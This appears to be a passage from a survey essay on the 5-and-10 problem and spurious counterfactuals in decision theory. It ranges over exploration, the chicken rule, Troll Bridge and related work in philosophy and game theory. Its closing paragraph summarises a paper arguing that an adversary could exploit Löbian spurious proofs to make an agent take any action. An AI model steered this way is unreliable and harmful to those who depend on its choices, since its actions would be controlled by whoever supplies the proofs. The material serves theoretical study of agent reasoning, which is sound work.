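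Uncertainty does not rule out spurious proofs either. Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure that it faces the 5-and-10 problem, and has a spurious proof that the ten pays nothing in this problem. That gives the five an advantage of 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 dollars. To outweigh this, the ten would have to be better by more than 95 dollars in the remaining 5 percent of cases.

One could reply that the agent has confused evidence with causes. The fault causes both the choice and the damage, so choosing the ten would not damage anything. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes a way to reason like this. For each action, the agent considers a copy of itself that is identical except that it automatically takes that action when it reaches this decision. A copy that takes the ten this way has no fault, so the agent gets the right answer. A commenter pointed out that the proposal works by restoring the separation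 between the agent and its world. This causes a problem when the world contains the agent's identical twin, because changing the copy does not change the twin.

### Exploring at random

Another remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent tries every action by choosing at random with a small probability, ε, and learns from the results. Suppose the agent with the faulty hardware explores in 1 percent of its choices, picking each bill half the time when it does. In a thousand choices, it will take the ten about five times by exploring and once because of a fault. Its average payoff from taking the ten is (5 × 10 + 2)/6, or about 8.67 dollars, so it learns that the ten is better and switches.

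The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat exploration as a separate situation and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices. It could also prove on other occasions that it was not about to explore, which would make the spurious proofs possible again. Demski and Garrabrant suggest making exploration unpredictable by having the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

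Exploration is risky for an agent that cannot be reset. In the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant notes that such an agent will sometimes explore an irreversible action, such as shutting itself off. The agent could instead explore extremely rarely and simulate worlds in which its source of randomness had come out differently. Getting good results this way requires assuming that the environment does not also learn from those worlds. Otherwise, the environment might punish the agent in this world for something it did only in another.

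A more basic difficulty is that an action can have different consequences when an agent takes it at random. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that sometimes acts at random to explore is applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. The interviewer may be unable to predict a theft that happens only through exploration, and may see no point in punishing a one-off.

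Suppose the job is worth 100 and the goods 150. An agent that steals only when it explores gets both, so it learns that stealing is worth 250 and honesty 100. If it adopts stealing as its normal policy, the interviewer will see this in its code and won't hire it, so it will get nothing. Exploration therefore makes the agent greatly overestimate the value of stealing, whereas without exploration its estimate might have been too low.

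### Infinitesimal chances

In the same comments, a reader called Gurkenglas proposed a way to keep the benefit of exploration without exploring. The agent gives every alternative action an infinitesimal probability ε, greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number, so it never settles on an action with certainty. Events with such a probability do not really happen, but because the probability is not zero, the agent avoids dividing by zero.

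Suppose the agent finds a proof that taking the five pays 5 and taking the ten pays 0. It takes the five with probability 1 − ε and expects 5 × (1 − ε) + 0 × ε = 5 − 5ε. Its actual expected payoff is 5 × (1 − ε) + 10 × ε = 5 + 5ε. Acting on the proof would therefore make its conclusion false, so such a proof cannot be obtained from Löb's theorem.

Garrabrant replied that this assumes the agent's utility is a linear function of its probabilities. In matching pennies, each of two players chooses heads or tails, and the agent wins if they match. Suppose the opponent can predict the agent's probability p of choosing heads, but not the choice itself. The opponent picks heads if p is below 1/2 and tails otherwise, so the agent wins with probability equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p. The agent never wins if p is 0 or 1, so if its utility were linear in p, it would never win for any p. But it wins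 half the time when p = 1/2. Gurkenglas answered that every value of p should count as a separate option, which gives the right result here.

Garrabrant's second example, in which identical twins get nothing if their choices differ, was harder to answer. Let p now be the agent's probability of taking the ten. If the agent can prove that the twin will make the same choice, its utility is 5 × (1 − p) + 10 × p, or 5 + 5p. But it may also prove by Löb's theorem that the twin takes the five, which makes its utility 5 × (1 − p) + 0 × p, or 5 − 5p. The proposal did not specify what to do with two conflicting formulas. Garrabrant assumed that the agent takes the five by default. Under that assumption, a proof that both twins take the five leads both to take it, which completes the Löbian argument.

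The infinitesimal chance protects the agent from proofs about its own action, but here the same proof applies to its environment, which includes the twin. Gurkenglas replied that the twin also has an infinitesimal chance of deviating, so the agent cannot prove that they will match. If both lean towards the ten, the agent's expected utility is (1 − ε)² × 10 + ε² × 5, which is practically 10. The reply is correct, but it doesn't rule out a Löbian proof that both lean towards the five.

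### The chicken rule

Garrabrant suggested that an agent with conflicting proofs could take an action that exposes the conflict. This is close to the chicken rule, under which an agent immediately takes any action it proves it will not take. Nesov calls this "playing chicken with the universe" because the agent makes a situation impossible by refusing to act as that situation requires.

In the original 5-and-10 problem, suppose there were a proof of "if I take the ten, I get 0". The universe's program also provides a proof of "if I take the ten, I get 10". Together they would prove that the agent will not take the ten. The rule would then make the agent take it, so the proof system would have proved something false. If the system proves only true statements, the first proof cannot exist, and the agent can find the correct payoffs.

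A reader of *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* asked whether an agent that does the opposite of what it is sure it will do can ever make a decision. Another reader explained that it can, because it decides by comparing expected utilities, not by predicting its own action. The rule of doing the opposite only ensures that the agent does not prove what it will do before acting.

The chicken rule is less reliable when the search for proofs is limited, because it was meant for a system in which anything that follows from provable statements is also provable. Garrabrant points out that a limited search might miss a proof of "I take the five" but find one of "I take the five and 1 + 1 = 2". The second statement would not trigger the rule, but the agent could still use it to complete the Löbian argument.

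### Looking for the highest provable payoff

Modal updateless decision theory gets a similar result by changing the order of the search. The agent starts with the highest possible payoff and looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to that payoff. If there is none, it moves on to the next highest payoff. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof, or a default action if it finds none.

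When choosing between the five- and ten-dollar bills, the agent first looks for a proof that some action pays 10. It cannot find a proof that taking the five pays 10, because it would then take the five and get only 5. It can prove that taking the ten pays 10, so it takes the ten and never considers lower payoffs. Like Fallenstein's agent that only has to get at least seven dollars, it makes the condition in the statement it proved true by acting on the proof.

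A small change to the problem defeats this design. Suppose the five still pays 5, but the ten pays 0 if there is a proof that the agent will not take it, and 10 otherwise. A program that always takes the ten gets 10, because a sound proof system cannot prove that it won't. The modal agent takes the five, at least if it uses the same proof system that determines the payoff.

To see why, suppose there is a proof that the ten pays 0, but the agent takes it anyway. The agent can easily prove that the five pays 5, so it would take the ten only if it had also proved that the ten pays 5 or 10. Either would contradict a payoff of 0, so together the proofs would establish that the agent does not take the ten. By the terms of the problem, the ten would then pay 0. So if there is a proof that the ten pays 0, it does pay 0 whenever the agent takes it. By Löb's theorem, there is therefore a proof that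 the ten pays 0.

This resembles the case of the hardware fault. The proof system cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot rule out cases in which the system has proved something false. The agent would take the ten only in those cases, and the ten is worthless in all of them.

### Shorter proofs as a guide

At a MIRI workshop, Garrabrant suggested a more general way to tell good counterfactuals from spurious ones. He conjectured that if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B", then B is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of A. This gives the right answer in the simple 5-and-10 problem. Proving that taking the ten leads to 10 only requires reading the universe's program, while proving that it leads to 0 requires going through the agent's own reasoning. The conjecture was deliberately informal, because defining "legitimate" would already have solved many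 of the problems the conjecture was meant to help with. Most people at the workshop thought it could not be right, but they had trouble finding a counterexample and nicknamed it the "trolljecture".

Sam Eisenstat then gave a counterexample in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. In terms of the bills, the ten pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, and the five always pays 5. The agent takes the ten only if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that the ten pays 10.

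Suppose the agent takes the ten. Then it must have found its proof, and arithmetic can verify this, so arithmetic proves both that the agent takes the ten and that the ten pays 10. But the ten pays 10 only if arithmetic is consistent, so arithmetic therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can do this only if it is inconsistent, in which case the ten pays 0. This argument is itself a proof in arithmetic that taking the ten leads to 0, and there is no proof of the opposite. By the conjecture, then, the agent would have got nothing if it had taken the ten, although it would in fact have got 10, since arithmetic is presumably consistent.

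Eisenstat thinks the problem is that the proof goes backwards from an effect, the agent taking the ten, to its cause, the success of the agent's search. The inference is valid, but people don't think this way about what would have happened. When statisticians use a causal network to ask what would follow from changing one variable, they cut the links between that variable and its causes and keep the links to its effects. Eisenstat says the example shows that this method lacks a good equivalent for logic.

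The counterexample also works when the proof search is limited. If the agent checks proofs of up to n characters, the length of the misleading proof grows only logarithmically with n. Any proof that taking the ten yields 10 must be longer than n characters, or the agent would find it and take the ten. Such a proof does exist, because running the agent's program shows that it takes the five, and anything follows from the false premise that it takes the ten.

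*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a revised conjecture, but a later note at the top reports that Eisenstat had found a counterexample to that too. Proof length is still useful as a definition to build on, and *Counterfactual Induction* uses it in a variant of logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. This variant gives definite answers about impossible worlds, but only by generalising the usual notion of a probability distribution. These answers follow from the definition, so they do not show that short proofs are a reliable guide to what would really have happened.

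### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat's best-known example is a decision problem originally meant as an objection to proof-length counterfactuals. Demski explained it in *Troll Bridge* (2019). An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and not crossing is worth 0. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

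The agent uses the modal design, which resists the spurious proofs in the ordinary 5-and-10 problem, and by default it does not cross. Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that B has a proof, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent can prove that staying put is worth 0, so it would cross only if it had proved that crossing is worth 10 or 0.
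3. Together with the proof of B, this gives a proof that the agent does not cross.
4. The system can also check that the agent found its reason for crossing, so it proves that the agent crosses. It is therefore inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if B has a proof, B is true. By Löb's theorem, B has a proof.

The agent does not cross, because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it did. *Troll Bridge* applies Löb's theorem under the assumption that the agent crosses, and a commenter objected that the theorem is not generally valid there. Taking the steps in this order avoids the problem.

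Demski objects to the agent's certainty about what would happen if it crossed the bridge, rather than to its decision to stay off it. The agent ought to be unsure, but it reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing. The decision itself is somewhat excusable, because the bridge is safe only if the agent's logic is consistent, and an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that its logic is consistent.

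Stuart Armstrong pointed out in the comments that the argument depends on what the agent does by default. If the agent crossed by default, crossing would no longer be a sign of inconsistency. Demski answered that one can adapt the troll to also blow up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. He also found it worrying if an agent is sensible only with the right default, since we may not know in advance which default is right.

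### Whether probabilities help

It seems that an agent that weighs risks should cross the bridge if it thinks arithmetic is probably consistent, since the risk is small. In the probabilistic version of the problem, the agent assigns probability zero to anything that can be logically refuted. It takes the action with the higher expected utility and stays put if there is a tie. It also follows a chicken rule, which makes it take any action to which it assigns probability zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule.

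Suppose again that there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, and that the agent crosses. Because its beliefs respect proofs, it cannot have expected crossing to be better than staying. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. As before, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, so the agent refuses to cross.

Demski notes that the agent would stay put even if the penalty for an explosion were only 0.000001. If the agent gave a safe crossing even a 1 percent chance, crossing would be worth about 0.1 and it should go. But it is certain that crossing would cause an explosion, so it does not weigh the two outcomes.

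Random exploration does not get the agent across the bridge either. Demski regards it as a relative of the chicken rule. An agent can take an action when it proves that it won't, when it assigns the action a probability of zero or below ε, or at random with probability ε. The troll considers exploration a dumb reason to cross, so it blows up the bridge if the agent crosses only because it is exploring, and a similar proof works. Demski says the result extends to an exploring agent that uses logical induction. Such an agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then one day discover the proof and stop. He does not give the derivation, which he describes as more complicated.

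The objection most relevant to real agents concerns their limited time. A commenter argued that "provable" could mean two things here. If it covers proofs of any length, an agent with little time might cross because it had not found the relevant proof. If it covers only proofs the agent could find, the usual form of Löb's theorem does not apply. Demski pointed to Critch's version of the theorem for limited searches, but conceded that the argument needs further assumptions because a limited search is not guaranteed to find the right proof.

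*Troll Bridge* therefore shows that probabilities alone do not protect an agent that fully trusts every proof. The argument's extension to agents with limited time is plausible but incomplete. It does not extend to ordinary reinforcement learning systems, which do no logical reasoning about themselves. A troll that punishes exploration can stop such a system from crossing if the system starts out pessimistic, because every attempt ends badly. A system that starts out optimistic crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski accepts that this is a real weakness of exploration, but considers it less serious than an agent refusing to cross regardless of its prior beliefs.

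### Is the refusal a mistake?

Some readers thought the agent was right. One commenter paraphrased its reasoning: if it crossed, it must have proved that crossing was a good idea, which means it must have proved its own consistency, so it must be inconsistent and the bridge would explode. Demski reports that defenders of proof-based decision theory say much the same and see nothing wrong with an agent believing that its action can determine whether arithmetic is consistent. He regards this as the crux of the argument.

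Demski illustrates his objection with a chess player who sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queen and that a poor player would bungle the next few moves, and so rejects the winning line. After a long exchange, Demski conceded that it can make sense to expect poor play after a move that looks poor, but not if the only reason to think the move poor is the poor play that would supposedly follow it. He could imagine deciding that the proof-based agent was reasonable after all. The probabilistic agent still seemed completely wrong to him, because it could have crossed as a calculated risk and had no independent reason to think that crossing was dumb.

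If he is right, an agent that uses the chicken rule fails at Troll Bridge. Dropping the rule would leave the agent open to spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common than problems like Troll Bridge. One possible response is that the bridge is too hard, and that agents will have to live with some vulnerability of this kind.

Another commenter suggested that the agent should stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof, or return to an earlier state of belief after finding it. Demski replied that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other conclusions were still unreliable. An agent that returned to an unchanged earlier state would repeat the same reasoning, so something in that state would have to change. The agent might then infer what it was meant to forget from the different path its reasoning took.

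Demski prefers to have agents learn counterfactuals from experience. An agent's expectation about an action has to match what happens when it takes that action, but it doesn't have to agree with everything the agent can prove about the action beforehand. An agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges can then expect to cross this one too. Demski acknowledged that this gives up the link between counterfactuals and logical entailment, and argued that any solution to Troll Bridge must do the same. The commenter worried that an agent willing to set aside a conclusive proof here might also do so in cases where the proof was right.

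Learning from experience also works only for actions that an agent sometimes takes. If the agent never crosses, it gets no evidence that could correct a low estimate of crossing. It therefore still has to explore, and it may meet an interviewer who treats a random theft differently from a deliberate one.

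## Predicting one's own choice in philosophy and game theory

The agent in the 5-and-10 problem loses money because it can draw conclusions about its own action before it acts. Philosophers and decision theorists have argued since at least the 1950s about whether someone who is still deciding can sensibly predict the decision. Game theorists have a related problem because they must specify what players believe about moves that nobody makes. Both groups studied problems that resemble the agent's, though neither had a proof-searching program in mind.

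### The case against predicting a choice while making it

In a 1977 paper on decision models, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn wrote that "probably anyone will find it absurd" to suppose that people have probabilities for things they control. Isaac Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) defends a similar view. Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) distinguishes two versions of it. The weak thesis is that people who are choosing do not give any of their options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that they do not give their options any probability at all. Levi applies his view only to the choice a person faces now, and accepts that people can predict what others will do and what they themselves will do later.

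Spohn's simplest argument is that these probabilities are not needed to make the decision. The formula for expected utility weights each outcome by its probability given the action, and does not include the probability of the action itself. Someone choosing between the bills needs to know what taking each would bring, but doesn't need to know how likely they are to take it.

He also had an argument about betting. Decision theorists often measure confidence by the bets a person would accept, so that someone who would pay at most 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains gives rain a probability of 0.7. Suppose a person choosing between the two bills can also bet that they will take the five. One bet costs 10 dollars and returns 16, and another costs 5 and returns 8. The ratio of price to prize is 0.625 in both cases, so anyone with a fixed probability of taking the five should accept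 both bets or neither. But the first bet makes a profit of 6 dollars, which with the five comes to 11, more than the ten. The second makes a profit of 3, which with the five comes to only 8. A sensible person would accept the first bet and take the five, but would refuse the second and take the ten, and no single probability explains both decisions.

Levi draws a more dramatic conclusion from bets. Suppose that a person who prefers the ten to the five can buy a bet that returns a dollar if they take the ten. They control both the bet and the choice, so they can buy the bet, take the ten and collect. They should be willing to pay up to a dollar for it. If betting rates measure probabilities, they must be certain that they will take the ten. Levi also holds that an option people are certain they will not take is no longer open to them, so the five is no longer an option. The same argument removes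 every inferior option from every choice, so the principles of rational choice have nothing left to exclude. He calls this "death to any non trivial account of rational choice", and avoids it by denying that people should use probabilities for their options when evaluating those options.

The agent in LessWrong's informal version of the 5-and-10 problem relies on the same kind of certainty, because it knows that it always takes the larger amount. Levi's argument shows how a rational chooser might become certain of this, and he treats the result as a reason to block the reasoning at the start. However, the certainty leaves Levi's chooser with nothing to decide, whereas it leads the LessWrong agent to take the $5 instead of the $10.

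### Three replies

Rabinowicz accepts that people have no betting rates for the options they are choosing among, but denies that probabilities have to be betting rates. Offering a bet on an event can change how likely it is. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek gives the example of falling asleep tonight, which he is highly confident he will do. If he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake trying, and his confidence would drop.

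Rabinowicz also finds a gap in the argument about the dollar bet. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but not to accelerate without being sure of swerving. Similarly, someone willing to take the ten and buy the bet may not be willing to buy the bet on its own. Levi replies that there is no room for such doubts if the person controls both choices. He also makes a more modest claim than his critics had attributed to him, which is that people can have probabilities for their options without contradicting themselves, but these are a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

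Hájek thinks that even rational people may doubt that they will choose rationally. Those who are certain of it may still have to deliberate to find out which option is rational. He also points to models by Brian Skyrms, in which deliberation consists of adjusting the probabilities of one's own choices. The chooser compares each option's expected utility with the average weighted by their current probabilities, and raises the probability of any option that does better. If someone starts with a probability of 0.1 for taking the ten, the average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5 dollars. The ten is worth more than that, so its probability keeps rising until it is close to 1. A poor initial prediction does no harm, because it does not affect what the chooser thinks each bill is worth.

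Rabinowicz suggests that self-prediction could even be useful, because someone who finds an option unattractive and thinks they are unlikely to choose it can save time by giving it less thought. That is good advice for most people, but it would make a spurious counterfactual harder to correct, because the agent would think least about the option it had wrongly dismissed.

James Joyce's reply is the most relevant to the 5-and-10 problem. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes it at length. Joyce holds that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling under the right conditions. A person who becomes more confident of deciding on the ten thereby gains evidence that they will, so these beliefs need no support from past behaviour. He agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, but he thinks keeping the probability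 of an act out of the calculation of any act's expected utility is enough to prevent it.

Liu and Price think the two sides mostly disagree about words. Joyce's opponents would use "intention" for what he calls a belief about a decision, and both sides allow a deliberating person to set aside evidence about what they are likely to do. The remaining disagreement hardly matters for an agent facing the two bills. The agent may never predict that it will leave the ten, or it may predict this and keep the prediction out of its estimates. In either case, it will not use the prediction to conclude that the ten is worthless.

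### Why an embedded agent may be unable to obey

Under the strong thesis, the 5-and-10 problem seems to disappear. The agent never assigns probability zero to taking the ten, so it never has to divide by zero. It can treat conditional probabilities as basic, as Hájek prefers for other reasons, instead of defining them as ratios. The probability of getting 10 dollars given that it takes the ten is then 1, so it takes the ten.

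Frank Ramsey came close to diagnosing the spurious proof in 1929. In a passage that Liu and Price quote, he allows that "If I do p, q will result" can be read as a material implication, "Either not-p or q". But he adds that it differs from an ordinary statement of that form because p is something "within our power to make true or false", and the person is not trying to discover whether it is true. The agent uses Ramsey's conditional without his qualification. It treats "I take the ten" as a claim to investigate, and if the claim turns out to be false, every conditional with that claim as its antecedent is true.

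People can often follow Ramsey by not asking how likely they are to choose each option. Liu and Price imagine someone whose phone predicts their choices from their past purchases and restaurant bookings. The phone has probabilities for the options, but its owner can deliberate without them because the two are separate. Rabinowicz considers a similar division within a single mind, with one module that predicts and another that chooses. Programmers could try to build an agent like this, but they would have to decide which information to withhold from the module that chooses.

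They would have to keep a great deal from it. Let A be taking the ten, and let E be any event whose probability depends on A. Rabinowicz notes that the probability of the act then follows from three other probabilities:

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not-A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)]

Suppose E is the event that a shopkeeper finds the till short tonight. The agent gives E a probability of 0.9 if it takes the ten, 0.1 if it does not, and 0.3 overall. It is then committed to a probability of (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.25, for taking the ten. To avoid having a probability for its action, it must avoid having one for E and for everything else its action might affect. Hájek objects to the thesis because it rules out these other probabilities too. If he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry only if he goes to Iraq, the thesis does not allow him a probability that she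 will worry.

An embedded agent faces a further difficulty because it knows its own program. Demski and Garrabrant point out that dropping the assumption of logical omniscience does not remove the problem, since an agent with limited reasoning may still work out what it will do. Its designers could hide the source code from it, but then it could not recognise a copy of itself. If they instead let it see the code but forbade conclusions about its own action, it might still reach an equivalent conclusion in another form.

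A proof system cannot leave out a theorem it can prove. The chicken rule makes an agent take any action it proves it will not take, which prevents proofs that rule out an action. In Levi's terms, the rule keeps every option a serious possibility until the agent acts. It is therefore a mechanical way of enforcing the weak thesis, and its problems with limited searches and the troll's bridge are evidence that a program cannot easily obey the thesis.

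In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) compares the logic of rational choice with the logic of truth and argues for a principle that blocks paradoxical self-referring reasoning. According to Liu and Price, he finds that assigning probabilities to one's current acts involves a circularity that no one can rationally justify. This closely matches the worry about an agent that reasons about itself, but the comparison with truth suggests a limit to this approach. Logicians can avoid Curry's paradox by restricting what they assume about truth, but this does not let them avoid Löb's theorem. Such a principle could stop an agent from acting on a spurious proof only if the agent could tell which proofs were spurious.

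### Conditionals about what cannot happen

If an agent cannot avoid knowing what it will do, it needs a way to reason about an action that its program provably does not take. The orthodox theory of counterfactuals, developed by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, does not provide one. To evaluate "If the bridge had collapsed, the train would have stopped", one considers the possible worlds where the bridge collapses, picks those most similar to the actual world, and checks whether the train stops in them. If the condition holds in no possible world, there is nothing to check, and the conditional is vacuously true, whatever its conclusion.

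The orthodox theory works for a person who happens to take the five, because in the most similar worlds where they take the ten, they have ten dollars. But what a program returns is a mathematical fact, so a program that returns 5 does so in every possible world. The theory then counts both "If it returned 10, it would get 10" and "If it returned 10, it would get 0" as true. It therefore improves on material implication only when the condition is false but possible.

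Lewis thought there were reasons to accept such pairs of conflicting conditionals. In a proof by contradiction, a mathematician may say that if there were a largest prime p, then p! + 1 would be prime, and also that it would not be. Together, these statements show that there is no largest prime. Similarly, two conflicting conditionals about taking the ten show that the agent does not take it. That conclusion is correct, but it does not help the agent decide whether it should take the ten.

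Daniel Nolan defended the main alternative in *Impossible Worlds: A Modest Approach* (1997). One of his examples is about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. It seems true that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America at the time would not have cared, and false that they would have cared. To explain this, Nolan added impossible worlds to the theory, with at least one for every impossibility. A conditional with an impossible condition is true if its conclusion holds in the worlds most similar to ours where the condition holds. Francesco Berto and Mark Jago developed the idea at length in the book *Impossible Worlds* (2019).

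With impossible worlds, counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are no longer all vacuously true, but this does not settle which action the agent should take. In one impossible world its program returns 10 and it gets 10, and in another its program returns 10 and it gets 0, so what it would get by returning 10 depends on which world is more similar to the actual one. Nolan suggested that every possible world is more similar to ours than any impossible one, but this does not rank the impossible worlds among themselves.

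For the two bills, the more similar world seems to be the one where the universe's program still works as written, so the agent gets 10. The ranking is less obvious for identical twins who get nothing if their choices differ. In one impossible world, this agent's program returns 10 while its twin's identical program still returns 5. This world changes fewer outputs, but an agent that uses it expects nothing from taking the ten. In another, both programs return 10. This world preserves the rule that identical programs do the same thing, and an agent that uses it expects ten dollars. Impossible worlds therefore give researchers a good way to state what they want from counterlogicals, but choosing an action then depends on how the worlds are ranked.

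### Players as machines

Levi thinks that game theorists would have to give up some standard assumptions if they accepted his thesis. They often assume that every player's rationality is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If players can also work out which moves are rational, each of them knows that they will not make an irrational move, and the weak thesis rules out this knowledge. Rabinowicz answers that most of the theory needs only a weaker assumption, that players believe everyone else is rational and take no position on their own rationality. Game theorists can then avoid the self-knowledge that causes trouble in the 5-and-10 problem, at least in games where each player moves once. In longer games, players may need to predict their own later moves.

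*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a claim about self-knowledge that it describes as weaker, in at least one respect, than the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. The claim is that if an agent is free to choose, its action cannot always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and its situation and even if it uses no randomness. Demski and Garrabrant give the simple case of an agent that decides to do the opposite of whatever a predictor tells it. The predictor must then either be wrong or not tell the agent its prediction.

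The economist Ken Binmore used this idea in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987). He proposed that game theorists treat players as computing machines, and showed that even a perfectly rational machine could not predict what every opponent would do. If a program always predicted correctly, someone could build an opponent that ran this program on itself and did the opposite of what it predicted. Turing had used the same technique to show that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

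Binmore's machines are much like the agent and the universe in the 5-and-10 problem, since they are programs that reason about programs, possibly including themselves. But his result is about a prediction that no machine can always make, whereas the agent in the 5-and-10 problem finds a valid proof, stops, and takes the $5.

### Moves that happen only by mistake

Reinhard Selten's work on equilibrium concerns the reasons for not taking an action. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies of the others. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market, and the firm already there threatens a price war if it does. If the newcomer stays out, it gets 0 and the other firm gets 10. If it enters and there is no price war, each gets 5. A price war would cost each of them 5.

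Staying out is the newcomer's best reply to the threat, and the other firm loses nothing by making the threat as long as the newcomer stays out. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but the threat is not credible, because the firm would lose 5 by carrying it out and gain 5 by accepting the competition. The newcomer avoids a good action because of what would supposedly follow, and so never tests whether it would.

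In 1975 Selten proposed ruling out such equilibria by supposing that every player's hand might tremble, so that each possible move has at least a small probability of being made by mistake. If the newcomer enters by mistake with probability ε, planning to fight costs the other firm 10ε more than planning to accept the competition. However small ε is, the other firm does better to drop the threat, and the newcomer then does better to enter. Selten required an equilibrium to be the limit of equilibria in games with smaller and smaller trembles. Hájek observes that players in this theory also have probabilities for their own trembles, which the strong thesis would not allow.

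Trembles also remove the division by zero in the 5-and-10 problem, and they closely resemble the infinitesimal chances that Gurkenglas proposed for spurious proofs. But the mistakes in Selten's model are independent and show nothing else about the player. The agent with faulty hardware also sometimes took the ten by mistake, but it still undervalued the ten because the same fault did other damage. Binmore similarly objected to trembles in game theory because an opponent that keeps making bad moves probably has a flaw in its thinking that will also affect its later moves.

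### A mistaken belief that experience never tests

A player in a trembling-hand equilibrium has correct beliefs about the others. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993), the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine studied players who learn about each other only from what they see. They defined an equilibrium in which each player does what is best given their beliefs, and these beliefs agree with everything that happens in the game. The beliefs can be wrong about moves that would follow an action nobody takes.

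Suppose a player can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note each day and spend it in a shop. The shopkeeper would accept either, but the player is nearly sure that the shopkeeper would refuse the ten as a forgery. If the player thinks the ten has probability q of being accepted, it is worth 10q dollars to them, so they take the five whenever q is below 1/2. The shopkeeper accepts the five and would have done so whether or not the player's belief about the ten was true, so Bayes' rule leaves q unchanged. After a thousand days, the player has missed out on 5,000 dollars without seeing anything surprising.

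If the player tries the ten once, the shopkeeper accepts it, q goes to 1, and the player takes the ten from then on. A patient player may try it deliberately. Suppose that each day counts γ times as much as the day before, and that one attempt would settle the matter. The attempt is worthwhile if

q > (1 − γ) / (2 − γ).

The threshold is 1/2 for a player who cares only about today (γ = 0), about 0.09 for γ = 0.9, and about 0.01 for γ = 0.99. A patient player therefore avoids most mistakes of this kind, but not those that come from a false belief held with complete certainty. A player with q = 0 sees no reason to experiment and could not use Bayes' rule to learn from the result.

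This is a very close counterpart of a spurious counterfactual, since a low estimate of an action persists because the player does not take it. It is much less like a spurious proof. The player's belief about the shopkeeper is false, and showing them the shopkeeper's policy could correct it without an experiment. The agent in the 5-and-10 problem goes wrong even though it has all the relevant information, since it has the universe's program from the start and can prove from it that taking the ten pays 10.

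The statement the agent relies on, "If I take the ten, I get 0", is also true when read as a material implication, because the agent does not take the ten. More reasoning therefore cannot refute it, and a trial would not either. If a hardware fault made the machine pick up the ten, it would have ten dollars, but the program would still have returned 5, and the theorem is about what the program returns.

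### What has no counterpart

The four comparisons give different results for each of these ideas:

| | Same question | Same formal structure | Same failure | Same remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No probabilities for one's own acts | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, if an agent can obey it |
| Impossible worlds | Partly | Partly | Yes, for vacuous truth | Only with a ranking of worlds |
| Binmore's machines | No | Partly | No | No |
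| Trembling hand | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, if mistakes are independent |
| Self-confirming equilibrium | Yes | Yes, for estimates that depend on experience | Yes, for the same estimates | Yes, for the same estimates |

Existing academic work covers nearly all of the general idea of a spurious counterfactual. Fudenberg and Levine described an estimate that persists because nobody tests it, and did so more precisely than most accounts in agent foundations. The faulty hardware adds a cause that affects both the action and the payoff, which statisticians call confounding and address with randomised experiments. The case of the security guard is the exception, because someone can read the agent's program and so a random trial has different consequences from a settled policy.

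Philosophers have asked the question behind the 5-and-10 problem, but their work only partly covers what makes the problem difficult. Spohn, Levi and their critics asked how someone can compare options while knowing which one they will choose, and Ramsey had already identified the conditional that misleads the agent. But these philosophers were mostly concerned with people, who can set a prediction aside. None of their rules explains how a program can do this when its knowledge of its own code implies the prediction.

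The spurious proof has the least in common with earlier work. Logicians knew that a false condition implies everything, and Gaifman had warned against circular reasoning about one's own choice. In the spurious proof, the search for a reason to act makes the condition false, and Löb's theorem guarantees that a long enough search will succeed. None of the philosophers or game theorists discussed here describes an equivalent process, in which a chooser with complete information reasons validly to the worse option.

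## Later academic papers on agents that reason about themselves

Several formal papers since 2019 deal with agents that know or predict their own behaviour, but few mention the 5-and-10 problem. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) does, and treats spurious proofs as a weakness an adversary could exploit. It considers an agent that takes an action whenever it finds a proof that it will. A proof that the agent takes the five would make it take the five, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The paper concludes that an adversary could make the agent take any action, and that the agent should be willing to defy such proofs, much as the chicken rule requires.

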